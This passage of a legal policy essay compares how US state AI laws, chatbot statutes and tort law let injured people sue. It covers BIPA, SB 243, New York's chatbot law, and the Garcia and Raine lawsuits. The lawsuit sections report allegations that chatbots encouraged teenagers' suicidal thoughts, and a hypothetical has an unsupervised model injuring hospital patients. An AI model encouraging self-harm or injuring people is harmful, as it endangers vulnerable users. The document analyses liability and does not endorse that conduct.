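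Lawsuits can also uncover evidence. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, could show how a system treated thousands of applicants, which an applicant can't learn from a single rejection letter. Colorado's attorney general can already subpoena such records without suing first, and the 2026 act requires companies to keep them for three years. Private discovery would therefore add most where the attorney general has not investigated. Existing discrimination law already allows some private discovery. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing a maker of hiring software under that law, and Goldberg and Hansen cite the case as evidence that current law is adequate.

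Trade groups have mostly objected to other parts of Colorado's law. In a 2024 letter summarized by the National Association of Attorneys General, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that the act could discourage small businesses from using AI and suggested filling gaps in existing law instead. Consumer Reports supported signing the act but wanted to close loopholes, such as the act's broad protection of trade secrets.

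### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The best-known test of a broad private right of action is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The 2008 law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. A person "aggrieved" by a violation can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the actual loss if that is greater.

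The act did not define "aggrieved". In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about an amusement park that had taken a teenager's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a person whose rights under the act were violated was aggrieved, even without further harm. Goldberg and Hansen report that nine BIPA cases were filed in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after it and more than 200 in the next. The figures come from a study published by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

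In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that a company violates the act each time it scans a fingerprint without consent. White Castle, a restaurant chain that scanned its employees' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe about 9,500 people $17 billion, or roughly $1.8 million each. The court said judges could award less and invited the legislature to reconsider the law.

The legislature amended the law in August 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. For 9,500 employees, that comes to $9.5 million if the company was negligent, or $47.5 million if it was reckless. Goldberg and Hansen discuss the $17 billion figure but not the amendment. The amendment fixed the most extreme problem without abolishing private suits, although employees can still recover $1,000 without having lost anything.

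The same Chamber of Progress study found that class members received an average of $506, while their lawyers received $11.5 million. The first figure is one person's payment, while the second is the fee for an entire legal team. If the lawyers took a third of the settlement, a common share, the class as a whole received about $23 million. A payment of $506 is a lot for someone with no measurable loss, but very little for someone whose faceprint has been stolen.

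There is some evidence that BIPA changed what companies do. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in a BIPA case and, in November 2021, announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete more than a billion faceprints. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit may have been only one cause. The link is clearer for Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from photos on the internet. To settle a BIPA suit by the ACLU in 2022, it agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses across the United States. These cases don't show how many ordinary employers started asking for consent. BIPA also limited what some consumers could buy. Sony, for example, declined to sell its robot dog in Illinois because of the law.

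Texas has a similar biometric law that only its attorney general can enforce. Enforcement was slow to start but powerful once it did. The law has been in force since 2009, but the attorney general first sued under it in 2022, seven years after the Illinois class action against Facebook began. The Texas suit was against Facebook's parent company, Meta, which settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois.

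The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which allows damages of up to $1,500 for each unlawful call or text, shows how quickly lawsuits can increase when a statute sets damages for each violation. Goldberg and Hansen count 2,788 TCPA cases in 2024, 67 percent more than in 2023, and 507 class actions in the first quarter of 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. These totals don't show how many of the calls were illegal, so the increase could reflect opportunistic lawyers, more unwanted calls or both.

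### The injury requirement and the missed safety report

Even if a statute lets anyone sue, a federal court may refuse to hear the case. Article III of the US Constitution requires private plaintiffs in federal court to have a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The US Supreme Court allowed only those 1,853 to seek damages over the false alerts, because an error that stayed in the bureau's files had not yet harmed anyone.

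The court compared the others to a woman who passes a reckless driver but gets home safely, so the risk she faced never materialized. Someone who faces a serious and imminent risk can still ask a federal court for an injunction, but a general increase in danger is not enough.

Article III does not bind state courts, so Illinois could allow BIPA suits without requiring harm beyond the violation itself. The same claim can therefore fail in federal court and continue in state court. States can also impose their own injury requirement, as California's voters did for consumer suits.

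This matters most for frontier-safety laws. Suppose New York changed the RAISE Act to allow private suits, and the hypothetical developer Larch failed to report a critical safety incident. Millions of people might be slightly less safe, but none of them would have a concrete injury. A federal court would dismiss their suit. A state court might hear it, but only if New York's rules and the amended statute allowed uninjured people to sue. If the legislature limited the right to people with an actual injury, nobody could sue over the missed report until an accident happened. Even then, a victim would have to show that a timely report would have prevented the accident. The attorney general could sue without an injured victim because the state can enforce its own laws in its own courts.

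### Intermediate designs

A legislature can allow private suits but limit them more than BIPA does. The simplest limit is to require an actual injury, as Colorado's consumer law does. Adding a private right with this limit to the 2026 act would let the rejected tenant sue if the landlord refused to correct the eviction record and the tenant then paid more for another apartment. A tenant who only received a notice late could not sue, but the attorney general could. Goldberg and Hansen would probably call the new right unnecessary because existing laws already compensate injured people. But discrimination law may not help a tenant whom the software rejected because of a clerical error.

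Another option is to drop statutory damages and pay only for proven losses. This would prevent demands for billions of dollars over harmless violations, but it would make many small claims too expensive to bring. Awarding legal fees to successful plaintiffs would help. For violations that threaten many people, a legislature could allow suits only for an injunction. The Clearview settlement suggests that such suits can be effective, since the restrictions it placed on the company mattered more than any payment to the people in the company's database.

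A statute could also require plaintiffs to notify the attorney general before suing. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals, makes private enforcers give officials sixty days' notice and bars their suit if an official is already prosecuting the violation. Under a similar rule in Colorado, the attorney general would have the first chance to act, and the company could use the sixty days to fix the problem. If the company didn't fix it and the attorney general took no action, the victim could sue. A notice requirement alone would not prevent weak claims, and private enforcers in California still send thousands of Proposition 65 notices a year.

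In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a data privacy bill that gave individuals a limited right to sue. According to Goldberg and Hansen, that right would have started in 2027, expired in 2029, and covered only suits against data brokers and companies handling data on at least 100,000 residents. Governor Phil Scott still vetoed the bill, objecting that letting individuals sue would make Vermont "more hostile than any other" state toward many companies.

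## Fitting the statute to lawsuits over actual harm: chatbot laws and tort liability

California, Oregon and Washington allow private suits over companion chatbots, despite the objections that kept such suits out of Colorado's act. Where no statute gives a right to sue, an injured person has to rely on tort law or general consumer law. A safety statute can still affect those claims, even if only the attorney general can enforce it.

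### What a violation of SB 243 costs

Under California's SB 243, "a person who suffers injury in fact" can recover $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) doesn't require this person to be the user, so a parent who paid for a child's treatment might also qualify. An earlier version of the bill, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, already included the right to sue, with the same remedies.

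Suppose an operator never sends the break reminders that the law requires for users it knows are minors, and 10,000 of them suffer an injury as a result. At one violation each, the operator owes at least $10 million, plus legal fees. If 100 of those users each had $50,000 in treatment costs, they would recover $5 million and the other 9,900 would recover $1,000 each, for a total of $14.9 million.

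The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which SB 243 doesn't define. Reminders are due every three hours. If each missed reminder counts as a separate violation and twenty were missed per user, the minimum rises to $200 million. The same uncertainty led to White Castle's $17 billion estimate under Illinois's biometric law.

Each plaintiff would have to prove that the operator knew the user was a minor, that it sent no reminder, and that the missing reminder led to an injury. The operator's records might prove the first two points for all plaintiffs. The third is much harder to prove because many teenagers would dismiss a reminder and keep chatting. Injuries also differ from person to person, so a court might refuse to hear the claims as a class action, and few people would sue alone for $1,000. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance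 Burdens on Many Companies* warns that damages "can be massive", but damages for missed reminders would reach that level only if thousands of people proved an injury.

### Oregon, Washington and New York

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, offers almost the same remedies. It makes one element easier to prove, because its duties toward minors apply whenever an operator "has reason to believe" that a user is a minor. A company can't avoid those duties by not asking users' ages. Like SB 243, the law gives the attorney general no role, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out.

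Section 6 of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) makes a violation of the bill an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls this a "backdoor" private right of action.

That right is narrower than California's. A private plaintiff under Washington's consumer law needs an injury to "business or property", and the state's courts do not count bodily injury or emotional distress. A family could recover its subscription fees, and a court could triple a small loss, but the family would need tort law to recover for the child's injuries. Gluck notes that the chatbot law doesn't add explicit statutory damages either.

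Washington could have excluded private plaintiffs by adding a few words. Its legislature did so in HB 1170, a bill on disclosing AI-generated content, which applies the same consumer law only to "actions brought by the attorney general".

New York considered the strongest private right of the three and then dropped it. As introduced in January 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) let anyone injured by a violation seek actual damages and punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something harmful and the user then did it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. This presumption would have relieved families of having to prove causation, the hardest part of their case.

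The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), gives only the attorney general a right to sue. Unlike the RAISE Act, it doesn't expressly forbid private suits, but a court is unlikely to infer a right that the legislature removed. Governor Hochul signed it on October 28, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The attorney general can act even against a company that is "about to" break the law, and can seek penalties, damages and the destruction of data.

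| Law | Who may sue | Injury required | Money at stake for 10,000 users with one violation each |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Injured people | Injury in fact | At least $10 million if all prove injury |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured people | Injury in fact | At least $10 million if all prove injury |
| Washington HB 2225 | Attorney general and people with a financial loss | Loss of business or property, for private suits | For private suits, proven losses, which a court may increase |
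| New York S. 9051-B | Attorney general | None | Up to $250 million in civil penalties |

New York's law thus carries far larger potential penalties, while under California's the money goes to victims. A legislature could do both, and California nearly did with AB 1064, which passed in the same session as SB 243. The bill would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. According to LegiList's *AB 1064*, the attorney general could have collected civil penalties, and a harmed child or the child's parent could have sued for actual damages.

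Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reports that technology groups had lobbied hard against AB 1064. His stated objection was to "such broad restrictions" on children's use of chatbots, not to the lawsuits, because he feared the restrictions could amount to a ban.

In September 2026 he signed another chatbot law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. The law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

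### Why legislators accepted suits over chatbots

Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) contrasts the new private rights with earlier, broader AI laws that relied mainly on attorneys general. One reason for the difference is probably that chatbot victims are easy to identify, while no one can yet appear before a legislature as the victim of an AI-made weapon. The law that Newsom signed in September is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His mother held his photograph at the event announcing it, according to Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

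The chatbot duties are also easier for courts to apply. A judge can determine whether a chatbot sent a reminder without deciding whether a frontier model is safe. Requiring an injury in fact limits the no-injury suits that industry fears most, but it would make a private right of action nearly useless for enforcing most duties in a frontier-safety law.

Illinois lawmakers deliberately avoided creating a private right of action. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments to SB 315, the state's frontier-safety law, clarified that it created no civil liability. But New York's retreat shows that identifiable victims do not guarantee one. Business groups still objected to the amended New York bill. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state's Business Council complained that the bill defined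 chatbots too broadly and would effectively ban minors from useful tools.

### Negligence and product liability

Families were suing chatbot companies before any of these laws took effect. Their lawsuits mostly combine negligence claims, which concern the company's conduct, with product liability claims, which concern the product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents sued in a San Francisco state court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but never ended a conversation.

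To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In *Raine*, the flagged messages matter most to the second point, because a company that detects a danger and does nothing looks less careful than one that never detected it.

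Causation is more contested. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that broke the chain of causation, though they made exceptions. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused the product, that he had thought about suicide before using it, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Product liability doesn't always require proof of carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective or lacked an adequate warning, and that this caused the injury. In California, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A plaintiff might argue that a chatbot's design is defective because it keeps a suicidal child talking when it could end the conversation.

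The first of these steps used to look like a serious obstacle, because courts often refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia* allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

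Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The families avoided a trial, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind California's courts.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new complaints by private plaintiffs in one week of October, alongside those of the eight attorneys general. Three came from Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that accuses OpenAI of negligence, in one case over the death of a 15-year-old. Families can therefore sue without a chatbot law. A statute like SB 243 gives them a settled duty, a minimum payment and legal fees, which US plaintiffs in ordinary tort cases usually have to pay themselves.

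### How a safety statute affects a tort claim

A statute that only public officials can enforce can still help a tort plaintiff. Most simply, it can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, a jury may conclude that a careful developer follows its framework. Documents produced under these laws can also become evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules for publishing reports on the annual audits that Illinois will require, and an audit showing that a developer skipped a test could help someone the model later injures.

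A stronger doctrine, negligence per se, treats the violation as carelessness. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a careful person would have. Garcia used this doctrine too, citing Florida laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors.

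A suicidal user could argue that SB 243's duty to maintain a self-harm protocol exists to protect people like them. The hospital patient injured by Larch's model would have a harder time, because SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes and Larch could argue that the legislature didn't have one patient's injury in mind. The doctrine might therefore help victims only after a catastrophe, and not after the smaller accidents that precede it. The patient would also still have to prove that the skipped test caused the injury.

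General consumer law offers another route. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over business practices that break some other law, even if that law gives them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking law after Congress repealed that law's private right of action. The Raines used the same statute, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had broken California's law against assisting suicide. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property and can obtain only restitution and an injunction. A customer who bought access to Larch's model because of its safety promises might get a refund, but the patient would get nothing because they didn't buy anything from Larch.

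A savings clause keeps these routes open. Under section 22608 of SB 1047, the bill's duties were in addition to those under other laws and did not limit existing rights or remedies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use similar language. Colorado's SB 26-189 rules out a new private right of action but does not abolish existing ones, so a rejected tenant can still sue for housing discrimination. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the tenant probably cannot sue over a missing notice under the state's consumer law.

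Similar savings clauses can have different effects because the statutes impose different duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and an injured person could have cited that duty in a negligence case. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and follow them, so if a developer commits to little in those documents, a plaintiff has few duties to cite. None of these clauses specifies whether a violation proves negligence, so judges will decide unless drafters write the answer into the statute.

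### Tort law and catastrophic risk

Some scholars want to expand tort liability much further. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence is too weak because a plaintiff has to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken. For an AI system that nobody fully understands, there may be no such precaution except not releasing it. Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers pay for the resulting harm no matter how careful they were.

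Strict liability still fails when the harm is more than the company can pay. Weil proposes charging for the largest risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, ordinary liability exposes the developer to only $100,000 of that. If the flaw that creates this risk is also likely to cause twenty small accidents, a court could make up the difference by adding about $5 million to the award in each.

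Such awards would be a major change, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If each small accident caused $500,000 in harm, the $5 million addition would reach that ratio. And if no small accidents preceded the catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case in which to award these damages.

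Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, plant operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents through a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion. The act caps operators' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for further losses. The damage from a pandemic could easily exceed any similar fund for AI, so insurance can improve developers' incentives without ensuring that victims get paid.

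Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks that relying more on tort law would produce bad safety standards. Juries without technical training would in effect set the standards case by case, and developers would learn the rules only after breaking them. Ball also argues that plaintiffs pursue the richest defendant instead of the one most at fault, so if a small company misuses a model and injures someone, the lawyers will look for a way to blame the model's developer. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposes that government-licensed private bodies certify developers, and that certified developers in return be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse.

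Ball's objection to juries applies mainly to negligence, because under strict liability a jury doesn't have to decide how a careful developer would have tested its model. But Weil's punitive damages would require someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is harder than judging a skipped test. The objection about rich defendants is strongest when a customer deliberately misuses a model. It is weakest when the model causes harm on its own, as in the hospital example, because the developer is then often both the richest defendant and the one best able to prevent the accident. A legislature could account for both cases by limiting liability for misuse and keeping it strict for harm that a model causes without human direction.

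### Bills to widen or narrow private claims

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, settling nationwide a question that the judge in *Garcia* answered for one app. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive this liability, and states could adopt stronger protections. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

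Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have gone in the opposite direction. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to a Wired report cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a report on the model would have been liable for a "critical harm" only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so people harmed by its carelessness would have had no claim.

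Besides publishing documents, the developer had to follow its protocol before releasing the model. Larch would have lost the protection for skipping the test only because it had promised to run it. These conditions did not apply to a model that the developer reasonably expected to be no more dangerous than one it had already evaluated. A developer that had written a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

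The shield covered only accidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. If a model running without human supervision seriously injured 99 hospital patients, they could all have sued for negligence, but with one more injured patient, none of them could have, as long as the developer met the conditions. Developers would have had the weakest financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, and the bill set no civil penalty to replace the lost claims.

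SB 3444 never got out of committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, after it missed several deadlines. Illinois adopted SB 315 two months later.
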